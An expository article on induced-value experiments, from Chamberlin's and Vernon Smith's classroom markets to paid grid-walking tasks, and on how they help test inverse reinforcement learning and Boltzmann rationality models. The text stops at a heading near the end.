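# Induced-value experiments: testing models of human choice when the true reward is known

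## Why inferring rewards from behaviour needs cases where the reward is known

In an induced-value experiment, the researcher pays participants by an explicit rule and so knows what they are trying to achieve. The economist Vernon Smith developed the theory behind such payments with markets in mind. Such experiments can also test methods that infer what people want from what they do. The best known are inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods, which come from machine learning. They take a record of someone's behaviour and return a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each state or action. The person is assumed to be trying to make the total of these numbers large.

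An IRL method has to assume something about how well people pursue their rewards in order to infer those rewards from behaviour. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward will usually be wrong too, and the error may not be detectable from the behaviour alone. When the experimenter has set the reward, researchers can check the inferred reward against the true one.

### A walk across six squares

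Suppose a person stands on a floor of six squares, in two rows of three, and wants to get from the bottom-left square to the bottom-right one. The square between those two is muddy. The person can step up, down, left or right, but not off the floor. Each step loses 1 point, stepping into the mud loses 1 more, and arriving earns 10. The straight route takes two steps, one into the mud, and scores 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 points. The detour through the top row takes four dry steps and scores 10 − 4 = 6.

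This is a small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task that takes several decisions. It has states (here the squares), actions (the steps), a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the person got there. The transition rule can include chance. In the five-by-five grid of ice and holes that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) built for *Human irrationality*, a step goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips to one side. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but this six-square task doesn't need one.

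A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the total reward the person can expect afterwards. At the start, stepping right has a value of 7 and stepping up has a value of 6.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

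A reward function lets a machine work out what to do in situations that the record of behaviour does not cover, where a copy of the behaviour is of little use. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess, where the reward is clear (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), with scrambling an egg, where nobody knows what numbers to write down. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to capture how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. This improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

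Ng and Russell noticed that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. They proposed heuristics for choosing among the candidate reward functions, but they assumed that the demonstrator (the person whose behaviour the inference starts from) makes no mistakes, which is not true of real people.

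### The Boltzmann model of imperfect choice

An assumption about how behaviour depends on the reward function, typical errors included, is a rationality model. The most popular one in reward inference is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ available in that state. The noise parameter β sets how closely the person's choices follow these values. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they get closer to always taking the best action. Some authors use a temperature, 1/β, instead. With β = 1, our walker steps right with probability e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁶), or about 73 per cent, and with β = 3 the probability is 95 per cent.

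Economists reached the same formula from a different assumption. In their models the person always picks the best option, but the observer cannot see everything that makes it best, such as the walker's new shoes. If these hidden influences follow a certain bell-shaped distribution, the choice probabilities take the Boltzmann form, as Rawat and Rust show. An early Bayesian version of IRL treated the same randomness as error. So the 27 per cent of walks that go the long way round may be mistakes, or they may be sensible responses to something the observer missed. We cannot tell which from the percentages, and the difference matters to anyone trying to help the walker.

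### What 73 per cent leaves open

Suppose an observer who does not know the rewards watches a thousand walks and sees 730 go straight. In the Boltzmann model, the natural logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, so this product is about 1. The data fit β = 1 with a difference of 1 as well as they fit β = 0.1 with a difference of 10. Another thousand walks would make the estimate of the product more precise but would not determine β or the difference separately.

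Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) point out in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that a careful player in a low-stakes game and a careless player in a high-stakes game behave identically, because their choices depend only on the ratio of value to temperature. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the same point about travellers. When Chan and colleagues kept β fixed and raised both rewards in their ice grid from 1 to 4, the simulated walker's behaviour moved closer to perfect rationality. This happened because the gaps between good and bad actions had grown, not because the walker had become more rational.

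For many purposes the missing scale is harmless. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best route. Our stranger could also still learn the relative sizes of rewards, such as how bad the mud is compared with an extra step, by watching choices all over the floor. Virk and colleagues tested this in simulated games by assuming a total reward size that was wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction. Their estimate of the temperature was off by the same factor, but the relative weights were correct.

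Assuming a fixed β can mislead researchers when they compare people. If two people each go straight 73 per cent of the time, a researcher who sets β = 1 for both will conclude that the outcome matters equally to them, but one may care ten times as much and have a β one tenth as large. The same error can arise when comparing one person on two days. If tiredness lowers β on one day and the researcher holds it fixed, the person will seem to want everything less that day.

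An experimenter who sets the difference in reward can work out β. Suppose walkers are paid $7 for the straight route and $6 for the detour, and the money far outweighs whatever they feel about mud. If 73 per cent go straight, β is 1 per dollar. If the payments have to be $70 and $60 for 73 per cent to go straight, β is 0.1 per dollar.

Van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, point out that a reward of 100 points need not be worth the same to every participant, and that no set of choices can separate β from the weight a person gives to points unless the researcher fixes one of them. The β per dollar measured in a paid task therefore depends on both how rational a person is and how much they value money. It may be low because the person is careless, or because they are rich and a dollar matters less to them.

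Knowing the reward lets us test the shape of the model. If β is 1 per dollar, the Boltzmann model predicts that people choosing between two options will pick the better one 73, 88 and 95 per cent of the time when it is worth $1, $2 and $3 more, respectively. If they don't, the model is wrong about them. When the reward is unknown, this failure may never be detected. Rawat and Rust show how to fit any behaviour perfectly, by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. A good fit to behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right reward, unless something else limits which rewards it may find.

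### Many pairs of reward and planning method

The difficulty of separating β from reward size is one instance of a more general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) model a person as a reward function and a planner, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it is given.

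A person who always walks straight to the right may want to reach the far square and plan well. But someone who wants nothing and steps right out of habit would take the same steps, as would someone who, on each square, wants only to take the step they take. So would someone who dislikes the far square exactly as much as the first person likes it, and always picks the plan that is worst by their own standards. A machine that accepted this last explanation and tried to help would keep the person from reaching the far square.

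More observation can resolve some ambiguities in IRL, but not this one. One that it can resolve arises if we add a bonus of 3 points for entering the top row and a penalty of 3 for leaving it. The two cancel on any walk that starts and ends in the bottom row, so behaviour there cannot show whether they exist. If there is a second goal in the top row, however, the altered reward function predicts a preference for it that the original does not. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that two sufficiently different environments can determine a reward function up to a constant. The proof assumes that the observer already knows how the demonstrator chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and show that many pairs of a reward function and a way of choosing still fit the person's policy, even when the observer has a complete and perfect record of it.

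When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and argue that this does not identify the right pair of reward and planner. Their argument is convincing for the perverse walker, because turning the sensible account into the perverse one takes only two minus signs, one in front of the reward and one in front of the planner, which add almost nothing to the program's length in any reasonable programming language.

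Their other claim is that the sensible account is more complex than the account on which the walker wants nothing. This is a conjecture, which they support informally by noting that human biases are many and hard to quantify, and that people disagree about what counts as rational. These points show that the sensible account is long, but not that a shorter one would produce the same behaviour. Perhaps the shortest program for a human being does include something like goals and habits of planning, though the problem of the two minus signs would remain even then.

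Breaking the tie takes what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot supply. An experimenter who pays people makes a modest assumption of this kind, that they prefer more money to less. This rules out the perverse walker, but not the one who steps right by rote, because that walker also collects $7. To detect the rote walker, the experimenter has to make the detour pay more and see whether the walker turns.

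### How much a wrong rationality model costs

A roughly correct model of rationality does not always lead to a roughly correct reward. Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators, each given a known reward and a known fault, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism or an illusion of control over chance events. They then computed what an observer should conclude from the behaviour if it knew the fault, and what it should conclude if it instead assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. The wrong assumption harmed the inference far more than the faults themselves did, and could leave the observer with a less accurate estimate of the reward than it had before seeing any behaviour.

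Their ice grid shows how this happens. A walker who looks no more than four steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby because the larger one is farther away than that. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. More encouragingly, an observer who assumed the right kind of fault but misjudged its degree often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

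Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how large such errors can get. They proved that even a tiny mismatch between the rationality model and how people actually behave can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward, if an adversary chooses where the mismatch occurs. They also proved that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the gap between modelled and actual behaviour, provided that a mathematical condition holds. Roughly, the condition is that raising the reward for an action never makes a person who already prefers it switch to something else. A more accurate model then lowers the limit on this error. Whether real people satisfy the condition is an empirical question, and Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem that violates it.

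### Where a true reward can come from

A researcher who wants to check an inferred reward needs the true reward to compare it with. Chan and colleagues used simulated demonstrators because their rewards are known by construction. They note that researchers can't choose which irrationalities a human participant will have or directly access the participant's reward function. Asking people to state their rewards doesn't remove the problem, because the researcher must then assume something about how accurately people report them. But a simulated demonstrator has only the faults that its programmer thought of. Success with it shows that a method can handle those faults, but not whether people have them.

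Reward inference ultimately matters for people who act on their own values, meaning whatever they care about apart from an experimenter's payments, such as the travellers in the Google Maps data. Engineers can check whether an inferred reward function predicts the next trip, but this check can't distinguish the sensible walker from the perverse one, because both make the same next trip. Outside the laboratory, the reward is only occasionally obvious enough to assume. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gains 1 from winning a game and 0 from losing it. With the reward fixed, they could infer what servers believe about the effect of serving in one direction or another.

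The remaining option is to give real people a reward, either by paying them according to a rule or by teaching them a goal and telling them to pursue it. Hong and colleagues did something close to the second with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player must land a spacecraft safely on a marked pad. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before they had travelled far enough sideways. An observer who did not know where the pad was could easily have thought they were aiming for the crash site. As the researchers moved their model of the player from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played, they inferred the pad's position more accurately. The study had only ten players, some of whom seem to have been the researchers' own colleagues, and the analysis pooled them into a single average player. Still, the players made a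 mistake that the researchers had not programmed in, and the researchers could recognise it as a mistake because they knew the goal.

Of these sources, only paid or taught rewards let researchers study real people while knowing the true reward. This raises two questions. The first is what such tests show about rationality models, since a model may predict behaviour well when given the reward (predictive accuracy) but fail to recover the reward when given the behaviour (inferential accuracy). The second is whether a model that passes with paid or taught rewards is still correct when the same people choose a job or a route home for themselves. Nobody knows the true reward in those cases, so applying the test results to them requires further assumptions.

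## Paid markets: how Vernon Smith gave traders known values

Economists first gave people known values to test the theory of supply and demand. The theory predicts a market's price and volume of trade from the most that each buyer would pay and the least that each seller would accept. Nobody can see these amounts in an ordinary market, so if the price differs from the prediction, the theory may be wrong or the economist may have misjudged the amounts.

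### Chamberlin's classroom market

In the 1940s the economist Edward Chamberlin avoided this problem by giving his Harvard students cards. A buyer's card gave the value of one unit of an imaginary good, and a seller's card gave the cost of supplying one. A buyer's profit was the value minus the price, and a seller's was the price minus the cost. The students walked about the room and bargained in pairs, and Chamberlin wrote each agreed price on the blackboard. Because he had written the cards, he could calculate the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer.

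Chamberlin published the results of 46 such markets in 1948. The number of trades was above the equilibrium number in 42 of them and equal to it in the other 4 (Bergstrom, 2004, *Experimental Markets and Chamberlin's Excess Trading Conjecture*). The average price was below equilibrium in 39, according to a passage from the economist Alvin Roth quoted in *chamberlin vs smith in roth 1995* (2016). Chamberlin concluded that economists had unconsciously assumed that the buyers and sellers in their theories knew the equilibrium, which real traders do not.

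A market of four people can produce too many trades. Suppose two buyers have values of $40 and $20, and two sellers have costs of $10 and $30. At any price between $20 and $30, only the $40 buyer wants to buy and only the $10 seller wants to sell, so the theory predicts one trade, with a joint profit of $30. But if the $40 buyer happens to meet the $30 seller first, they can agree on $35, and the other two can then agree on $15. These two trades earn a joint profit of only $20. Economists would call this market 67 per cent efficient, because the traders earned two-thirds of the possible profit. Economists can calculate this figure only because they know all the traders' values and costs.

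Bergstrom proved that if people keep trading until no remaining buyer and seller could profit from a trade, the number of trades can't fall below the equilibrium number. Chamberlin's procedure guaranteed that his markets met this condition. When he found that two students had missed a profitable trade, as he did in four or five markets, he counted it as made, at the midpoint between their two cards. Bergstrom and Eugene Kwok examined similar markets in 31 classrooms and also often found more trades than the equilibrium number, but a few classrooms had fewer.

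### Smith's two changes

Vernon Smith had taken part in Chamberlin's market as a student, and recalled that the graduate students thought it rather silly. Bergstrom (2002), in *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science*, quotes his account of lying awake one night in 1955, when he was at Purdue University, rethinking the experiment. Smith decided that Chamberlin had been right to run an experiment but had chosen the wrong market. He reasoned that to show that markets do not reach equilibrium, one should test a market with a good chance of reaching it, so that a failure would be informative.

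Smith replaced private bargaining with a double auction, the system that stock exchanges use, in which buyers and sellers call out offers to the whole room and anyone on the other side can accept. He also repeated the market over several "days". Traders started each day with the same cards as before, so they could learn from the previous day's prices.

The results astonished Smith. In the first market reported in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962), the values on the cards ran from $0.75 to $3.25, and the equilibrium price was $2.00. No trader knew the value on anyone else's card. The average price was $1.80 on the first day, $1.86 on the second, and $2.02 or $2.03 on each of the last three. The typical gap between a price and equilibrium fell from 11.8 per cent to 3.5 per cent over the five days. Eight of Smith's ten tests showed a strong tendency towards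 equilibrium. In one of the two exceptions, the price was still around $3.30 when the equilibrium was $3.10.

Smith changed both the trading rules and the number of days, so comparing his results with Chamberlin's doesn't show how much each change mattered. People with the same kind of card can still behave very differently under different rules, so knowing what they want is not enough to predict what they will do.

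Neither Chamberlin nor Smith had paid anyone at this point. Smith asked traders to think of the difference between the price and the value on their card as pure profit, so these were taught rewards, and most of the markets converged anyway. In his next published experiment, in 1964, he paid cash to traders in a colleague's classroom. Bergstrom estimates that successful traders earned the equivalent of about $35 in 2002 money. Unlike instructions alone, payment gave Smith a reason to believe that traders were acting on the values on their cards.

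### Deriving demand from a payment rule

Smith set out the theory in *Experimental economics* (1976), based on seminars he had taught at Purdue from 1964 to 1967. It rests on a single postulate, nonsatiation: given a costless choice between two options that differ only in how much money they yield, an autonomous person will always choose the one that yields more. This means that a person's utility for money, U(M), a number for how much an amount M is worth to them, always increases with M. The postulate does not specify how fast it increases.

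Suppose the experimenter promises to redeem whatever a buyer acquires, paying R(q) in total for q units. If each unit costs p, the buyer is left with R(q) − pq, and will choose the quantity that makes U(R(q) − pq) as large as possible. At that quantity the derivative is zero:

U′(R(q) − pq) × (R′(q) − p) = 0

Since more money is always better, U′ is positive. The other factor must be zero, so R′(q) = p, where R′(q) is what the experimenter pays for one more unit. If each unit redeems for less than the one before, the buyer should keep buying until the next unit would redeem for no more than it costs.

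For example, suppose a buyer can redeem a first unit for $5, a second for $4 and a third for $3, and the price is $3.50. The first unit earns $1.50 and the second earns $0.50, but the third would lose $0.50, so the buyer should buy two units and earn $2. At a price of $4.50 the same buyer should buy one unit, and at $2.50 all three. These quantities make up the buyer's demand curve, and adding up all the buyers' curves gives the market's demand. A rich student and a poor one with these redemption values should make the same purchases at any given price, even if a dollar matters more to one of them, because the same purchases earn each of them the most money.

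The method also works with several goods at once. If the experimenter pays $2 for each unit of good A and $1 for each unit of good B, a participant should be willing to give up two units of B for one of A. This rate doesn't depend on the participant's utility of money, which cancels out. The payment rule resembles the reward functions that IRL methods try to recover, which often give a weight to each of several features.

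Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, argued that induced values are no more artificial than the values of shares, bonds and banknotes, which also come from the rights attached to them. A trader with no right to redeem a unit would have no reason to buy it, just as an investor would have no reason to buy Chrysler shares that carried no claim on Chrysler's earnings.

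Smith's derivation identifies the best choice but not how reliably people will make it. The second unit in the example adds $0.50 to the buyer's earnings. If the buyer follows the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing two units over one is 62 per cent when β = 1 per dollar and 99 per cent when β = 10 per dollar.

### What else traders might care about

The postulate applies only to a "costless" choice by an "autonomous" person, and Smith's three qualifications come from those two words.

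The first is that trading takes effort. People have to follow the offers, do sums and speak up, and the last few trades in a market often earn almost nothing. People will skip these trades if the trouble outweighs the profit, so experimenters usually pay a small commission on every trade. The commission was 5 cents in two experiments that Smith described in 1980.

The commission works because it offsets the trouble of making a trade, which the experimenter can't observe. If a trade feels like 5 cents' worth of trouble, the buyer in the example will stop when the next unit earns less than 5 cents, instead of buying until the next unit earns nothing. The experimenter knows the gross value of each unit but not its net value after the trouble of trading. Smith called this a principle of indeterminacy.

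Carelessness could also make people miss such trades. A trader who follows the Boltzmann model will make a trade that gains them nothing only half the time. With β = 10 per dollar, a commission of 5 cents raises this to 62 per cent. So an increase in trades under a commission does not by itself show whether traders had been saving effort or making errors. One way to tell would be to look for trades at a loss. Careless traders would sometimes make these if the rules let them, but saving effort cannot explain them.

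Smith's second qualification is that people may enjoy a game for its own sake. This isn't a problem if they enjoy a larger profit more than a smaller one, since they will still try to do what the experimenter wants. This enjoyment may explain why his unpaid markets converged. But Smith found "points" without money a weak and erratic motive, and thought that results from make-believe profits depended more on the particular experimenter, group and task. According to Bergstrom, Smith later found that inexperienced participants approached rational behaviour more quickly when the rewards were larger.

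Boredom can distort an experiment more than a lack of enthusiasm, because it can look like a preference. Cox and Sadiraj (2018), in *Incentives*, describe an experiment by James Cox and David Grether in which people put a selling price on a gamble with a top prize of $16. A clock showed a price that started at $16 and fell by 5 cents a second, and people were supposed to leave the auction when it reached the lowest price they would accept. The clock took 243 seconds to fall to $3.85, the gamble's average payoff. When the payoffs were imaginary, many people left early, and an observer who trusted their prices would have mistaken impatience for a love of long shots. With real money at stake, they waited long enough to give prices that matched their other choices.

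The third qualification is that people may care about what others earn. Smith found that prices converged more slowly when traders could see each other's payoffs. Suppose, for example, that every buyer values a unit at $4, every seller can supply one for $3, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to $3, where the buyers take all the profit. But a seller who knows the buyers' values may refuse to sell at a price that gives the buyer the entire $1 gain. Cox and Sadiraj report that double auctions of this kind are highly efficient when values are private and traders get a small commission, but that making the values public hinders convergence.

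Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel had found something similar in 1963, in experiments where participants played competing firms. When players could see each other's payoffs, some tried to earn as much as possible, some tried to beat their rival and some tried to maximise the total, so the same payment rule had produced three different reward functions. When players knew only their own payoffs, the theory that they maximise their own earnings predicted their behaviour well. Fouraker and Siegel also made players competitive by paying a bonus to whoever earned more, or cooperative by paying a bonus for a high joint total.

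### The requirements of 1982

In *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982), Smith turned these ideas into a list of requirements for an experiment. He credited three of them, salience, dominance and privacy, to the economist Louis Wilde.

Nonsatiation is the old postulate that people prefer more of the reward to less. With it, the experimenter doesn't need to know how much each participant values money.

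Salience means that the reward depends on what participants do, by a rule that they understand. A fee for turning up is not salient, as Healy points out in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*. It gives participants no reason to choose one action over another, whereas paying them the difference between an item's value and its price does. Participants who misunderstand the rule may pursue a reward that the experimenter did not set.

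Dominance means that the reward matters more to participants than the effort, boredom, pleasure and other personal effects of taking part. It addresses the first two of Smith's qualifications, and the commission is one way to achieve it.

Privacy means that participants know only their own payoffs. This addresses the third qualification, because people can't easily envy or pity earnings they can't see. A final requirement, that laboratory findings also hold elsewhere under similar conditions, is about applying the results rather than controlling values.

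Dominance is hard to verify because the experimenter can't directly observe the private burdens that the pay must outweigh. The experimenter can raise the pay and see whether behaviour changes, but the result is ambiguous because larger stakes also reduce errors in the Boltzmann model. If people do better for more money, the original pay may have been too low to outweigh those burdens, or the higher stakes may have made people more careful.

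Privacy has a different limitation, because it would make some experiments pointless. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Players who cared only about their own earnings would accept any positive offer. A survey of 37 studies, which Cox and Sadiraj summarise, found that players offered about 40 per cent of the sum on average and rejected about 16 per cent of offers. To test whether people play as theory predicts, the experimenter generally has to tell them both players' payoffs, which lets them care about more than their own earnings.

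Large enough payments may restore the experimenter's control even here. In an experiment in India, Steffen Andersen and colleagues raised the sum from 20 rupees to 20,000, when the average daily wage was about 100. The rejection rate fell from 36 per cent at the smallest sum to 4 per cent at the largest. People presumably still disliked unfair offers, but rejecting one now meant giving up much more money.

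### When the payoffs are uncertain

Deriving demand required only the assumption that utility rises with money. When payoffs depend on chance, the shape of the utility function matters too. Suppose a participant can have $40 for certain, or toss a coin for $90 or nothing. The coin toss is worth $45 on average, so a person who maximises average earnings will take it. A person whose utility is the square root of the amount should take the $40, because it has a utility of 6.3 and the coin toss has an expected utility of only 4.7. Both people prefer more money to less, and neither is making a mistake.

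Economists call the first person risk neutral and the second risk averse. This difference makes it harder to test how well people pursue a known reward, because the payment rule alone no longer determines the best choice. Someone who turns down the coin toss may dislike risk or may have misjudged the odds. The same problem arises in many auctions, where a higher bid improves the chance of winning but reduces the profit from winning.

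C. A. Smith, a different Smith, proposed a remedy in 1961, and Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf first used it in an experiment in 1979. The experimenter pays people in lottery tickets, each of which gives, say, a 1 per cent chance of winning a fixed prize. The only final outcomes are then winning and not winning. If winning has a utility of 1 and not winning has a utility of 0, expected utility equals the probability of winning.

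With tickets instead of dollars, a subject chooses between 40 tickets for certain and a coin toss for 90 or none. The certain option gives a 40 per cent chance of the prize, and the coin toss gives half of 90 per cent, or 45 per cent. Anyone who wants the prize should take the coin toss, whatever their attitude to risk with money. In theory, the experimenter has made everyone risk neutral in tickets.

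The theory assumes that people combine the two stages of chance correctly, and that they care only about the overall probability of winning. *Money does not induce risk neutral behavior* (Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, 1999) tested whether the method works in practice. Participants chose between lotteries and put values on them, with one group paid in money and another in tickets. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality than the group paid in money. The gap grew when participants had easy access to each option's average payoff, which is the information they needed to behave as the theory predicts.

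Experimenters largely stopped using the method after that, but later evidence has been mixed. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, tested the procedure in its simplest form and found a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, gave 119 people in Heidelberg two standard tests of risk attitudes, using tokens that each carried a 1 per cent chance of winning €5. Only 34 per cent made the risk-neutral choice in the first test and 17 per cent in the second. In the second test, which allowed the closest comparison, their choices did not differ significantly from those of 947 people who had played for money in earlier studies at the same laboratory.

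The Heidelberg result casts doubt on the payment method and also on how to interpret caution in these tests. Curved utility for money can't explain caution about tickets, because everyone ends up with either €5 or nothing extra. If people are about as cautious with tickets as with money, some of what looks like a considered dislike of risk may be a rule of thumb or a misunderstanding.

Even if the method worked perfectly, it would suit only some questions, such as whether risk-neutral people behave as a theory says. Cox and Sadiraj note that it could mislead a researcher who wants to know how well the theory predicts the behavior of ordinary people with their own attitudes to risk.

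Payment in tickets is also a problem for testing rationality models, because it fixes the best choice only for people who already handle probabilities as expected utility theory requires, and that is part of what the researcher wants to test. A less elegant approach is to remove most of the risk. Oechssler and Sofianos cite experiments in which people received the average result of many plays, such as 50 auctions with the same bidding rule, and their behaviour was much closer to risk neutrality.

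### Why the goods have no names

Smith's traders bought and sold units of a good that had no name or use. Smith warned in 1976 that realistic labels, such as wheat or medicine, can destroy the experimenter's control over how traders value the good. A trader may feel that nobody should profit from medicine, and then the redemption value is no longer the only thing that affects their choices.

The way the ultimatum game is described can change how people play it. Dale Stahl and Ernan Haruvy gave some players the usual verbal description of dividing a sum of money, and showed others the same game as a bare diagram of moves and payoffs. With the diagram, 69 per cent of proposers made the most selfish offer available and 96 per cent of responders accepted it. With the verbal description, the figures were 23 and 49 per cent. The payment rule was the same, but talk of sharing money seems to have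 made players think about fairness.

Induced-value experiments strip away what people ordinarily care about, which would be a defect in most studies of human behaviour. They do this because the experimenter can be sure what reward participants are pursuing only as far as the experiment keeps their own values out.

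## Coloured tiles at two cents a point: demonstrators who act and demonstrators who teach

An experimenter can test IRL by paying people to walk across a small grid and having a program work out from their routes what the payment was for. Ho, Littman and colleagues reported an experiment close to this design in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). They wanted to know how people behave when teaching a task instead of just doing it, so they gave two groups different instructions and payment rules. Because they had set the reward in both groups, other researchers could later use their data to test which rationality model recovers it.

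### The grid and the pay

Participants moved a circle around a grid one square at a time. A round ended when the circle reached a yellow goal, which was worth 10 points. White tiles were worth nothing. The other tiles were orange, purple or cyan, and each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points for every step onto it), so there were eight possible reward functions. Each point was worth 2 cents, so reaching the goal earned 20 cents and a dangerous step cost 4 cents.

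Ho and colleagues recruited sixty people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded two whose data were incomplete, leaving 29 in each group. Participants first trained on all eight reward functions. For each one, they learned by trial and error which colours lost points, then applied this knowledge to a new grid without feedback. The training helped to meet Smith's requirement of salience, since participants saw how their steps affected their points.

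In the test rounds, the researchers told everyone which colours were safe. One group, the doers, earned points for their own walk. The other group, the teachers, earned points in the same way but also knew that a learner would watch their path without seeing the points, then walk a different grid. The teachers expected the learner's points to be added to their own bonus.

The learner's grid had to differ from the teacher's. On the same grid, the learner could have copied the teacher's path without knowing what any colour was worth, and the teacher's best strategy would have been to walk straight to the goal.

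*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), a longer analysis of the same experiment, reports that every teacher received the bonus they would have earned if the learner had done as well as possible. A careless teacher therefore earned as much from teaching as a careful one. This probably did no harm, because the teachers thought the bonuses followed a slightly different rule.

### How the teachers walked

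Doers took efficient routes to the goal. Teachers wandered over the safe colours, stayed on them when they could have used white tiles, and stepped back and forth across the border between two safe colours. Teachers returned to an earlier square an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for doers. After reaching their first coloured tile, teachers spent 87 per cent of their steps on coloured tiles, compared with 82 per cent for doers. Teachers also spread their visits more evenly over the different colours.

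A simpler experiment in the 2016 paper found the same tendency with places instead of colours. The grid had three possible goals, and for several steps some routes to one goal looked like routes to another. People trying to show a partner where the reward was chose the less ambiguous route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people just collecting it.

The teachers lost no points by taking detours, and the two groups earned about the same from their own walks. An anonymous reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that published the paper, explained that a long path over safe tiles earns exactly as much as a short one. Someone who cared only about points would therefore have been indifferent between the two.

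The doers clearly preferred short routes, presumably to save time and effort, although nobody was paying them to. So their true reward was not quite the one the experimenters had set. Larger payments for reaching the goal would not have changed that, because they would have raised the value of every safe route by the same amount. If each step had cost a fraction of a cent, the payment scheme itself would have given the doers a reason to take short routes, much as Smith's commission gave traders a reason to make trades that earned almost nothing.

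*Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) deals with the problem in the model instead of the payment rule. Its simulated doer has a discount factor of 0.99, so each extra step reduces the goal's value by 1 per cent. A step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the route and so lowers the goal's value by about 0.2 points. At the chosen temperature of 0.08, the simulated doer is about ten times as likely to step towards the goal as away from it. This reproduces the doers' short routes, but the discount factor is a guess about people's own values and is not based on the payment rule.

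### What standard IRL learned from each group

Ho and colleagues analysed the paths with a standard method called maximum-likelihood IRL. It adjusts the weight of each colour until the observed path is as probable as possible for someone who follows the Boltzmann model. It treats every path as an attempt to earn points, even if the demonstrator was teaching. The only constraint the researchers set was that no colour could have a positive weight.

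The method came closer to the true weights with the teachers' paths than with the doers' paths. The 2016 paper shows these distances on a chart without giving the numbers. When the researchers simulated teachers and doers, the method again came closer with the teachers' paths.

A doer's path can be uninformative. Suppose only orange is dangerous, and a doer reaches the goal entirely over white tiles. The doer may have been avoiding orange, or all three colours, or none of them. A teacher who takes a detour to cross purple and cyan but walks round orange rules out most of these possibilities.

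People also learned more from the teachers. In the 2018 experiment, Ho and colleagues showed all 464 paths from the test rounds (58 people, eight rounds each) to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe. These participants earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 5 cents for each wrong one. The odds of a right answer were about 1.5 times as high when they watched a teacher's path as when they watched a doer's.

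The researchers also told some of these observers that the person on the screen was trying to show them which colours were safe. This multiplied the odds by about 1.14, and the researchers found no sign that it helped more when it was true, with teachers' paths, than when it was false, with doers'. Perhaps it just made observers pay closer attention, though one might have expected it to mislead those watching a doer.

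### A model of teaching

To infer rewards from a teacher's path, a program needs a model of how teachers choose. The one in the 2018 paper starts from an imagined observer who takes every path to be a doer's. At each step this observer revises the probability of each of the eight reward functions. The teacher's reward for a step is then

points earned + κ × (rise in the observer's probability for the true reward function)

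where κ sets how much the teacher cares about being understood. The teacher chooses among steps by the Boltzmann rule, using this combined reward in place of points alone.

The model can explain the odd habit of stepping back and forth if the imagined observer expects people to make many mistakes. Ho and colleagues gave this observer a temperature of 3, far above the 0.08 of their simulated doer. Suppose someone can step onto either an orange tile or an equally convenient white one. At a temperature of 3, they will choose orange 50 per cent of the time if it is safe and 34 per cent of the time if it is dangerous. An observer who starts out undecided will therefore think orange 60 per cent likely to be safe after one such step and 76 per cent likely after three. At a temperature of 0.08, hardly anyone would step on a dangerous tile, so a single step would convince the observer that orange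 was safe and there would be no reason to go back.

### Which mistake is safer?

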